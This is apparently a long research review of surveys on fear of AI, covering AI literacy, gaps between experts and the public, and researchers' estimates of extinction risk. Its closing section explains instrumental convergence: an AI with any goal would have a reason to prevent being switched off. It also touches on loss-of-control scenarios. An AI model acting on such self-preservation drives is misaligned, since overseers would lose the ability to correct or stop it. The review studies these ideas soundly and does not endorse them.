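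Worry about jobs may be one reason for the latest rise. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years. By 2026, 73% did. People at the start of their careers have the most working years ahead of them, so they may be reacting to their job prospects more than to anything new they have learned about AI.

### Daily life and extinction

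Most of these figures come from a question about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" (Pew Research Center, 2026). The 25-country survey asked about the same idea, and Gottfried and colleagues asked about AI's effect on society over 20 years. None of these questions mentions extinction.

Few people seem to have extinction in mind when they answer. Gottfried and colleagues asked Americans what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and only about one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction. Kennedy and colleagues asked people who rated the risks high to explain why in their own words. The most common answer (27%) was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, for example by making people lazy. Another 17%, or about a tenth of all adults, mentioned people's ability to control AI. Even some of these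 people had more ordinary concerns. For example, a man in his sixties thought society would be too slow to regulate the technology.

Wen and Chen came closest to asking about extinction. One of their three questions on risk was whether AI would "challenge the continuity of human society". But they averaged the answers with those to two other questions, including whether AI would change people's standard of living, which an optimist could also agree with.

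Schooling could therefore be related quite differently to fear of extinction than to concern about AI in daily life. A lawyer who likes the chatbot she uses at work might say she is equally concerned and excited about AI, and still think there is a one in ten chance that a later system kills everyone.

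## Do people who understand AI fear it less?

People who do better on a test of AI knowledge tend to fear AI slightly less. When people rate their own knowledge instead, the results range from no link with worry to a fairly strong one. Much of this variation comes from what researchers count as knowledge and fear.

### Testing what people know

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies, six of which included a test of objective AI literacy. The three marketing researchers mainly wanted to know who is keen to use AI. They measured fear in only one study, to check whether it explained their other results.

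They used two multiple-choice tests. For the first, they wrote 47 questions and cut them to 25 on the advice of data scientists, programmers and ChatGPT. One question asks what training data is for. Another asks whether an algorithm can be biased against a group of people (it can, even if the data and training are correct). For the second test, they took a published list of 17 skills that make up AI literacy, had two chatbots each write a question on every skill, and kept the better of the two. Probably the easiest question asks which of four things does not run on AI (a basic calculator).

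Both tests cover the basics. In two of the online samples, the median score on the shorter test was 13 out of 17, so it does little to distinguish an engineer from someone who reads technology news. None of the 42 questions covers arguments about AI safety, such as why an AI system might resist being switched off.

Some of the answers are debatable. One question asks how people program AI systems, and the correct answer is with computer code. Answering "using data" counted as wrong, although learning from data distinguishes machine learning from ordinary software. Answering that AI systems program themselves also counted as wrong, and people who believe that may well be more afraid of AI. As with Wen and Chen's quiz in Taiwan, a question like this could produce a little of the link between low scores and fear.

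### Less fear and less enthusiasm

The study that measured fear recruited 1,000 participants through a website that pays people to answer surveys. They took the 17-question test and rated four statements from 1 to 7. Each statement expressed a fear that AI would make us lose our humanity, turn against humans, make humans obsolete, or make people unable to connect with each other.

Fear was 0.09 points lower for each extra correct answer, so someone with 15 correct answers would be, on average, a little under half a point less afraid than someone with 10. The correlation was about −0.11, which means test scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in fear. A short test measures knowledge imperfectly, so the true link may be somewhat stronger. The result supports the view that people who know less tend to be more afraid, but not Hilliard and colleagues' claim that ignorance is one of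 the greatest drivers of fear.

Tully and colleagues did not adjust this result for other differences between people. In another of their studies, men scored higher on the same test (a correlation of 0.21), and Pew found that women worry more about AI. Judging by those gaps, gender might explain about 0.02 of the 0.11. General knowledge could matter more, since scores on the AI test correlated at 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. But the people who answered the questions on fear did not take that quiz. They may have been less afraid because they understood AI or because they were well informed in general.

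Less fear of AI did not go with more enthusiasm for it. In most of the studies by Tully and colleagues, people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. When the researchers asked four groups, 432 people in all, what they expected, more than 60% of each group predicted the opposite. All 36 senior executives at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI. The correlations below are derived from the published statistics.

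| Study | Participants | Measure of keenness on AI | Correlation with AI literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Share of people who agreed with four statements about AI products | −0.60 |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
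| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements from Study 1 | −0.07 |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human for ten tasks | Negative or positive, depending on the tasks |

The largest figure, from Study 1, is the least informative. The study measured a country's "literacy" with an index of its AI workforce, which included job titles, programming activity and online courses. A country can have many AI engineers and a public that knows little about AI. The link also shrank by about two-fifths after adjustment for income, education and life expectancy. One of the four statements was that AI will profoundly change the respondent's daily life, which a frightened person could easily agree with.

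Pew's finding that the most educated Americans interact with AI most often does not necessarily contradict Study 3. Pew asked how often people thought they interacted with AI, and someone who knows that search engines use AI will count more interactions. Tully and colleagues asked about particular kinds of tools, such as image generators and writing assistants.

People with low scores were keener to use AI than people with high scores, even though they found it more frightening. They also thought it less capable in Study 5, and less ethical to use in a separate survey of 202 people.

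### Why AI can seem like magic

Tully and colleagues explain this odd combination by comparing AI to a conjuring trick. AI now does things that seem to require human qualities, such as judging whether a joke is funny. A person who doesn't know how it works may assume it has a sense of humour. Its performance then seems magical, and the awe this inspires makes the person want to use it. Someone who knows that the system matches patterns in a large collection of jokes is less amazed, just as people are less amazed by a trick once they know how it's done.

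The surveys are consistent with this account. In Study 4, people with lower test scores agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry" (a correlation of −0.34). In Study 5, people with lower scores found AI more magical and felt more awe (both correlations were −0.21). But participants answered all these questions in one sitting, and the researchers didn't teach them anything about AI, so the surveys can't show that learning how AI works makes it seem less magical.

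Study 7 tested the explanation more directly. The researchers wrote ten pairs of tasks, each pair from the same line of work, in which one task seemed to need distinctly human qualities and the other did not. The news reporting pair, for example, was writing an opinionated editorial and checking facts and sources, and the health care pair was counselling dying patients and analysing test results. Each participant saw only one kind of task and rated, from 1 to 7, whether they would prefer a human or an AI to do it.

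With each extra correct answer on the literacy test, preference for AI fell by 0.12 points for the distinctly human tasks and rose by 0.08 points for the others. This fits the theory. Nobody finds it magical when a computer checks facts, so people who know more about AI are more willing to let it do this because they tend to think it more capable.

The reversal concerns which tasks people would give to AI, and Study 7 did not measure fear. A knowledgeable person may not want a chatbot to counsel a dying relative because they think it would do the job badly, even if they aren't afraid of it.

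An extra experiment gave the theory weaker support. Tully and colleagues asked 1,032 people whether they would use AI to write a song for a friend's birthday, describing AI music as magical to half of them and practical to the other half. People with lower scores were keener to use it, and this correlation was stronger in the magical version (−0.12) than in the practical one (−0.06), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

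The theory explains enthusiasm about AI but not fear of it. The same misunderstanding might cause both, since a machine that seems to have feelings might seem wonderful to talk to and also capable of turning against people. Tully and colleagues do not report whether the people who felt the most awe were also the most afraid.

### Self-rated literacy and AI anxiety

Studies that use self-ratings often find a stronger link with fear. In *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,482 students at 11 universities in Sichuan, China. The students rated their own awareness, use, evaluation and ethical handling of AI in 12 items. A second questionnaire measured their anxiety in four areas: learning about AI, losing work to it, AI getting out of control, and humanlike machines. Students who rated themselves higher tended to be less anxious. The correlation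 was −0.434, which corresponds to about 19% of the variation in anxiety, or about 15 times the share in the study that used a test.

Satmaz and Adıyaman (2026), in *AI literacy is directly associated with positive attitudes*, gave versions of the same two questionnaires to 335 trainee teachers at one university in Türkiye and found a much weaker correlation of −0.178. Little of the difference is due to the Turkish students answering the literacy items less consistently, which pulls a correlation towards zero. With a standard correction for inconsistency, the earlier correlation would be about −0.47 and this one about −0.22.

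The trainee teachers who rated their AI literacy higher had more positive attitudes to AI (a correlation of 0.29). Anxiety, however, had almost no correlation with positive attitudes (−0.01).

### Confidence in the literacy score

Confident people tend to rate their own AI literacy highly and to feel less anxious about AI, so scores on literacy and anxiety questionnaires can be correlated even if knowledge has no effect on anxiety.

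A calculation with invented numbers shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that self-rated literacy is an equal mixture of knowledge and confidence, and that knowledgeable people are no more confident than anyone else. If knowledge has a correlation of −0.1 with anxiety and confidence has one of −0.5, then the correlation between self-rated literacy and anxiety is the sum of these two divided by the square root of 2, or about −0.42. Zeng and colleagues found almost exactly this correlation. If knowledge had no relation to anxiety, self-rated literacy would still have a correlation of about −0.35 with it.

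The nursing students also filled in a questionnaire on "self-efficacy", or how confident they were in using AI. Self-efficacy had a correlation of 0.509 with self-rated literacy and −0.425 with anxiety. These figures imply that the correlation between literacy and anxiety would weaken from −0.43 to about −0.28 among students with equal self-efficacy. This adjustment may remove some of the real effect of knowledge, since people who learn to use AI well have good reason to become more confident. The remaining correlation may still partly reflect confidence, because the students rated their own literacy.

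The questionnaires overlap too. A student who struggles with new AI tools will probably rate herself as poor at using AI and also report anxiety about learning it. Some students may also overstate their literacy and hide their anxiety to look competent, a risk Zeng and colleagues mention. Both effects would strengthen the negative correlation, but students who agree with whatever they read would weaken it by raising their scores on both questionnaires.

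Training is a better guide than self-rating to what students have had a chance to learn. In both studies, anxiety did not differ significantly between students with and without AI training. On an anxiety scale from 21 to 147, nursing students with formal AI training averaged 74.9, and those without it averaged 77.3. The trained students rated their AI literacy slightly higher. Their courses may have been short or poor, but if knowing about AI greatly reduced anxiety, the gap would probably be larger.

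### Knowledge that reveals risks

Learning about AI can also give people new reasons to worry. In *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness*, Na, Liu and Yan (2026) surveyed 441 consumers about medical AI and about chatbots for everyday conversation and companionship. The researchers expected people with higher AI literacy to see more social benefit in AI, which would attract them, but also more risk, which would put them off.

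People with higher literacy were more willing to use both chatbots and medical AI. The researchers estimated how much of this link was due to perceived benefit and how much to perceived risk. For each additional point of literacy, willingness to use chatbots rose by 0.32 points through perceived benefit and fell by 0.03 through perceived risk. For medical AI, willingness fell by 0.08 through perceived risk, and the effect through perceived benefit was not statistically significant. The pattern fits the researchers' prediction, but the effects through perceived risk are small, and the one for chatbots is barely distinguishable from zero.

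Na and colleagues found that people with low literacy were less keen on companionship chatbots than people with high literacy. This is hard to reconcile with the theory about magic, which predicts that people with low literacy would be the keenest, because companionship seems a distinctly human task.

In a study of college students, those who understood how ChatGPT processes language were more likely to notice when it made things up. Noticing these errors may make a student more worried about relying on AI for medical advice, but also more doubtful that AI could ever take over the world. A single score for "perceived risk" might hide both changes.

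### No link in the Clearer Thinking survey

Travis M.'s *Study Report* describes a survey that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. The 403 American participants rated their own knowledge of AI and then rated how concerned they were about 16 issues, on a scale from 0 ("not at all") to 4 ("extremely"). Three-quarters had an average rating above 2, the point on the scale labeled "somewhat concerned".

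Self-rated knowledge had almost no relation to average concern. The correlation was −0.06, and if there were no link, chance would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about a quarter of the time (p = 0.24). Travis M. also checked whether people with middling knowledge worried more or less than people at either end, and found no such pattern.

The survey can't rule out a weak link. It had 403 respondents, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.16 and +0.04. That range includes the −0.11 that Tully and colleagues found with a test, so the two results are compatible. It does not include the −0.43 from the nursing students, even though that study and the survey both used self-ratings.

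The most likely reason is that they measured different kinds of fear. Participants in the Clearer Thinking survey were most concerned about misinformation, scams and authoritarian governments' use of AI. Being good with ChatGPT may make a student less nervous about learning to use AI at work, but it won't stop someone from cloning her voice with AI and asking her parents for money. When Travis M. asked about AI in general, 55% of participants were highly concerned about its effects on society and 35% about its effects on their own lives.

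Only one participant claimed to know nothing about AI, and only ten called themselves experts. About three-quarters said they had at least moderate knowledge. The survey therefore compares people who think they know a fair amount with people who think they know somewhat more, and it can't show whether experts worry more or less than everyone else.

Participants rated their general concern before and after reading about the issues, but Travis M. doesn't report how their ratings changed. The report instead compares two randomly chosen groups, one that read a one-sentence definition of each issue and one that also read a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher in the second group, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Everyone read at least the definitions, so the comparison tests whether more detail adds to people's worry, not whether first hearing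 of a danger does.

### People who overrate their knowledge

Four of the 403 participants in the Clearer Thinking survey (1%) called themselves world-class experts on AI, which is far too many for a survey of ordinary Americans. A high self-rating doesn't always mean much knowledge, though some of the four may have clicked carelessly.

Finding out whether overconfidence is related to fear requires both a self-rating of understanding and a test. The studies above that linked self-ratings to worry didn't include a test, and Tully and colleagues used a test without a self-rating. Wen and Chen used both in Taiwan, and found that only the self-ratings were linked to lower perceived risk. This suggests that overconfidence about AI may go with less fear. With GM food, by contrast, the strongest opponents overrated their understanding the most.

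Measuring overconfidence by subtracting people's test scores from their self-ratings can mislead, because a higher test score lowers the result. If people with higher test scores are less afraid, "overconfident" people will tend to look more afraid, even if confidence has nothing to do with fear. A better method is to put self-ratings and test scores into the same analysis and see how well each predicts fear when the other stays the same.

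### Questions that come close to extinction

Most of these results provide little evidence about fear of extinction. The anxiety questionnaires come closest because they include items on AI getting out of control, but both research teams combined those with items about jobs and learning. Na and colleagues measured perceived risk because they thought consumers worried mainly about data security, ethics and social equality.

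Tully and colleagues came closer by including the statements that AI will turn against humans and that it will make them obsolete. But they averaged the answers with those to two other statements, about losing our humanity and losing touch with each other. The small drop in fear among people with higher scores could have come mostly from these other two, which have nothing to do with a hostile AI.

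*Cognitive impairment and danger to humanity, or personal assistant and learning tool?* (Jovančević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of 472 people in Serbia about ChatGPT. People with higher AI literacy were more likely to see ChatGPT as a good assistant and learning tool. People with negative attitudes to AI in general were more likely to see it as an existential threat.

The Clearer Thinking survey had a separate question on superintelligence, defined as AI that drastically surpasses human abilities and gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity". Superintelligence ranked 13th of the 16 issues, below job losses, bias and plagiarism, although the average answer was still above "somewhat concerned". People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others too, and the average correlation between two issues was 0.48.

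For individual issues, Travis M. lists only correlations stronger than 0.15, and none of them is between self-rated knowledge and concern about superintelligence. A correlation as weak as the −0.11 from the study with a test would have been left out. Also, only half the participants read that a superintelligence "going off the rails" could end all life on Earth. The other half read only the short definition, which mentions harm to humanity, so the question was not quite about extinction.

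## Are AI researchers less worried than the public?

In the United States, AI researchers are far less likely than the public to be mainly concerned about AI. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (April 2025) compares 1,013 AI experts with 5,410 American adults, all surveyed between August and October 2024. Of the experts, 15% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 51% of the public.

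Higher education can't account for such a large gap in concern between AI experts and the public. In Pew's 2025 survey, 43% of Americans with a postgraduate degree were mainly concerned about AI, so they were much closer to the rest of the public than to AI experts.

### Where experts and the public differ

| | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
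| Highly concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Highly concerned about loss of human connection | 37% | 57% |
| Highly concerned about bias | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 70% | 66% |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | 57% | 55% |
| Expect a positive effect on the country over 20 years | 56% | 17% |

The experts were much less worried than the public about jobs and human contact, but just as worried about bias and false information. Among the experts, 56% feared that the government would regulate AI too little, compared with about 60% of the public. So the 15% figure doesn't mean that experts think AI is safe.

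Pew recruited its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences were on business, policy or ethics, so the group includes people who study AI's effects without building it. The results describe only the experts who replied, because Pew had no reliable figures on the whole profession to adjust for who replied and who didn't.

In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public (the abstract gives 1,110). As in their 2024 paper, participants rated short statements about the next ten years of AI, such as "AI creates many jobs" and "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness and overall value, which allows a closer look at how people reach their overall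 verdict. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100.

| Average rating | AI experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25 | 13 |
| Risk | 19 | 35 |
| Benefit | 15 | −5 |
| Overall value | −4 | −20 |

Experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public, and they thought the developments were more likely to happen. But even their average assessment was very slightly negative, though not statistically different from neutral.

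Brauner and colleagues stress that the two groups also weigh risk differently. They worked out the formula that best predicted each group's verdict from its ratings of risk and benefit. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts, but only about twice as much for the public.

Experts are more positive than the public because they expect more benefit and less risk from AI, not because they weigh the two differently. If the experts' own ratings of risk and benefit go into the public's formula, the predicted verdict is about 0, slightly more positive than the −4 they actually gave. That prediction is 20 points above the public's verdict. The experts' higher ratings of benefit account for about 14 of those points and their lower ratings of risk for about 6.

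In an earlier study, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao (2022) surveyed researchers in the United States who had published on AI. They saw about as much risk in it as the public did but considered it more beneficial. Bao finished this work before ChatGPT appeared, so the scientists' optimism isn't just a product of the recent boom.

None of the Pew questions above is about extinction, but one of the German statements was that AI will destroy humanity. The public thought this more likely than the experts did, and the same was true of people losing control of AI. The experts thought it more likely that AI will favour certain groups of people. The German expert sample was small, and Brauner and colleagues recruited it partly through their own contacts. The question also covered only ten years, so it doesn't show what the experts expect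 in the longer run.

### A greatest worry and a lesser one

Researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open-ended question, "What worries you most about AI?" In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam concludes that they mostly aren't. Of the 3,718 answers analyzed, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI in line with human values and under human control. Malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%) were all more common.

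These results are good evidence of what comes first to researchers' minds, and they count against the idea that the profession as a whole is preoccupied with extinction. But a question about people's greatest worry doesn't measure how much they worry about other things. Parents who say they worry most about their daughter's exams may still think there is a real chance of a house fire, and may pay for insurance against it every year.

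The ranking also depends on how finely the coder divides the answers. Karanam sorted most of them by hand, and "losing control of AI" could reasonably go under existential risk or under alignment and control. Together, those two categories would contain up to 7.4% of answers, about as many as jobs. The total could be lower because some answers counted under more than one heading (the percentages in the full list add up to about 137%). Merging malicious use with misuse would create a much larger category, so no regrouping would put extinction near the top.

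### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asks them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". It has run the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2023 survey had 2,778 participants, of whom 1,321 answered the question in that general form. Their median answer was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very large numbers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

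The results of the 2024 survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, did not appear until September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment had doubled to 10%, but the mean had risen only to 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%, and he takes this to mean that the field can't agree on anything.

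The doubling of the median exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer this kind of question in round numbers, such as 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when the share answering at least 10% rises from 49% to 51%. Portfolio reports that 51% of researchers gave at least 10% when AI Impacts combined three versions of the question. A fairly small number of people could therefore have moved the median, although the mean also rose, which suggests slightly more worry.

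### Optimists who think extinction is possible

These probabilities are compatible with Pew's finding that few experts are mainly concerned about AI. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 70% chance that AI turns out well for humanity, a 20% chance that it makes little difference and a 10% chance that it ends in extinction. She could honestly tell Pew that she is more excited than concerned, tell University College London that misinformation worries her most, and tell AI Impacts that there is a 10% chance of extinction.

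*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that about two-thirds of the researchers surveyed in 2023 thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

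The 2024 AI Impacts survey asked about concern as well as probability. It described particular scenarios for the next thirty years, and 46% of researchers said that a powerful AI with badly chosen goals deserved substantial or extreme concern. False information again ranked higher, at 83%. Researchers in both surveys worried most about how people use AI, but the share who took runaway AI seriously was many times larger in the AI Impacts survey, which asked about it directly, than in the London survey.

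The researchers were concerned but disagreed about how fast AI should be developed. When asked what global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 34% slower and 29% the current pace. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted to be a higher priority.

A small, more recent poll shows a similar mixture. Cybernews, a technology publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers online in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 48.5% expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run and 29.1% expected a bad one. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or more, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. Researchers most often chose malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years (37.9%).

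### How far to trust the numbers

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts frames its question. Someone who has never thought about extinction may feel that it would be impolite to answer a serious question with zero. The London researchers avoided this problem by not mentioning extinction, but as a result they learned only about people's biggest worry.

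Wording affects other answers in the survey. The 2024 participants gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. The two questions sound nearly the same, so the 56-year gap shows that the participants don't have precise forecasts.

AI Impacts got more consistent results from its different wordings of the extinction question. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome that bad, depending on the wording. In 2024, the mean was 18.3% for the general question and 18.2% for the three versions combined. But every version is about a disaster on that scale, so the consistency doesn't rule out the possibility that the subject itself influences people's answers.

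Low participation is another problem. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in 2024, and only about 10% of the people it invited replied. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, but so may enthusiasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review, warns that such surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its participants. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, defends its methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust it is.

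The numbers also can't show whether researchers fear extinction less than the public does. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll in which 53% of American adults said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. About half of the researchers gave extinction or disempowerment at least a 10% chance. The public looks more worried, since few people would call a 10% chance "likely", but the two groups were asked about different outcomes, and "somewhat likely" doesn't correspond to a specific probability.

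### The dispute of 2016

People were arguing about what experts believed before most of these surveys existed. Müller and Bostrom (2016) polled several groups of experts for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, and the experts put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. Bostrom, a philosopher, had also written *Superintelligence*, a well-known book about the danger.

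Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote in MIT Technology Review that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they thought superintelligence would arrive. More than nine in ten of those who answered chose "more than 25 years" or "never".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, pointed out in the same magazine that Etzioni had asked about the timing of superintelligence, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", even though he was one of the best-known people warning about the danger. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away may still want to start preparing for it now.

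Etzioni had a better point about who counts as an expert, since Müller and Bostrom had included people at conferences on the philosophy of AI and on human-level AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* says philosophers of AI and people in similarly speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, compared with about 7% among technical researchers. The technical researchers' estimate is only about a third as large, but it still doesn't come close to dismissing the risk.

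The one-in-three figure is also easy to misread. It was an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome, but Brauner and colleagues describe it as meaning that a third of the experts considered the development bad or extremely bad. If every expert had put the chance of a bad outcome at one in three, the figure would have been the same, even though all of them would have thought a bad outcome less likely than not.

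### Why experts are more positive

Women worry more about AI than men do, and most AI researchers are men, but this explains little of the gap between experts and the public. In the risks chapter of Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, 11% of male experts and 24% of female experts were mainly concerned. Since the figure for all experts was 15%, about seven in ten must have been men. If half had been women, the overall figure would have been about 17.5%, narrowing the 36-point gap with the public by less than 3 points. Even female experts were far less likely to be mainly concerned than men in the general public (46%).

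A more plausible explanation is that AI is better for the people who work on it. Among the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally and 15% expected it to harm them. Among the public, only 24% expected to benefit and 43% expected harm. This would also explain why the experts and the public differ so much over jobs but not over false information, which affects everyone who reads the news.

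Yampolskiy blames researchers' lack of fear on career interest. Pew has some evidence for this. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those who worked for companies. But people protecting their salaries should also oppose regulation, and more than half of all the experts worried mainly about too little of it. In the London survey, researchers in industry were as likely as those in universities to name existential risk, though so few in either group named it that a small difference would be easy to miss.

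The gap could also be a selection effect. Few students spend years learning to build something they expect to be useless or harmful, so AI researchers may have been optimistic about AI before they began studying it. Brauner and colleagues mention an earlier comparison by Crockett and others in which computer science students trusted AI more and saw less risk in it than the general public did. Crockett and others attribute the difference to education, but those students had also chosen to study computer science.

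Selection can work the other way too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people arriving at an event on the subject at Harvard University, who answered a version of the AI Impacts question. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times the median among AI researchers in 2023. The wording may explain part of the gap, since the organisers asked about "unimpeded" AI advances. But people who attend an event about extinction from AI are hardly typical. If some of them later go into AI safety research, they will already be worried when they start.

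The remaining explanation is that experts understand AI better, and their knowledge does change some of their expectations. When Pew asked whether today's AI would drive people around better than a human driver, 51% of experts and 19% of the public said yes. Experts were accordingly much more likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% compared with 33%), but they were less likely to expect fewer jobs overall (39% compared with 64%). Greater technical knowledge might therefore make a person more worried about one harm and less worried about another.

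In other fields, experts sometimes see more risk than the public does. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which health experts saw smoking and obesity as more dangerous than other people did. With nanotechnology, the public saw more risk than the experts, and the researchers who found this thought the difference came from values as well as knowledge. Technically skilled people may also be unfamiliar with the arguments about extinction.

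These explanations are hard to separate because AI researchers differ from the public in all of these ways. The gender mix contributes little. The large gap in expected personal benefit, and the German evidence that expected benefits matter more than perceived risks, suggest that much of the difference in worry comes from what people expect to gain from AI. Following students from before they start studying AI, and comparing them with similar students in other subjects, would help show how much understanding AI contributes to the difference.

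### Scientists in other fields

Scientists outside AI would make a useful comparison because they have scientific training but their careers don't depend on AI in the same way. There is very little data on them. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the highest estimates, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg. Other participants thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and some said nobody knows enough to give a number.

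Three mathematicians at one university may well talk to each other, so their answers are weak evidence about mathematicians in general. But their answers show that people can know a great deal of science, not work in AI, and be far more afraid of it than the typical AI researcher.

Superforecasters are also outsiders, although few are scientists by profession. In the estimates that Hilliard and colleagues cite, they put the chance of extinction from AI at about an eighth of the experts' figure. But superforecasters gave a higher chance of a smaller disaster than experts did in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026. Their median estimate was a 70% chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the experts' median was 62%.

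## Are experts who know the safety arguments more worried?

AI experts who say they know the research on AI safety are somewhat more worried about catastrophe than experts who don't. The main evidence is Field's survey of 111 AI experts. The link in that survey was weak, and a handful of professional safety researchers may account for most of it.

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% replied. Most of those he emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of his own LinkedIn contacts, and AI safety researchers who had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge. ERA funded the survey, which he ran during that fellowship.

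### Four ideas from safety research

The survey asked people how well they knew four ideas.

- The alignment problem is how to keep AI in line with human values.
- Scalable oversight means ways of checking and controlling AI systems as they become more capable than people. The difficulty is that a supervisor can't easily mark work she doesn't understand.
- Instrumental convergence is the prediction that AI systems with different goals will share some sub-goals. A system told to cure a disease and a system told to make money would both fail if someone switched them off, so both have a reason to prevent it.
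- Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if we were wiser, better informed and had more time to think.

| Idea | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know a fair amount, or know it well |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

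The paper's abstract understates how many experts had heard of instrumental convergence. It puts the share who "had heard of" it at 21%, but that is the share who claimed fair or good knowledge of it. Another 16% must have chosen "Know a little", and some of the remaining 63% had heard the term without knowing what it meant, so more than 37% of the experts had heard of it.

Not knowing a specialist term is also fairly normal. In the same survey, 41% of the experts had at most heard of Markov random fields, a concept from their own field.

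People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge by themselves in sufficiently advanced AI. This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer said they knew the term.

### Tools and agents

Field concludes that AI experts hold one of two views. Some see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that claims of catastrophic risk are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. Others see AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a piece of software. They expect it to try to preserve itself, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Experts who held the tool view were generally less familiar with safety research.

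He found these views by looking at which beliefs went together, and he counted correlations as weak as 0.25, so many experts could still hold a mixture of them. For example, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both. These answers are compatible, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want researchers to take it seriously.

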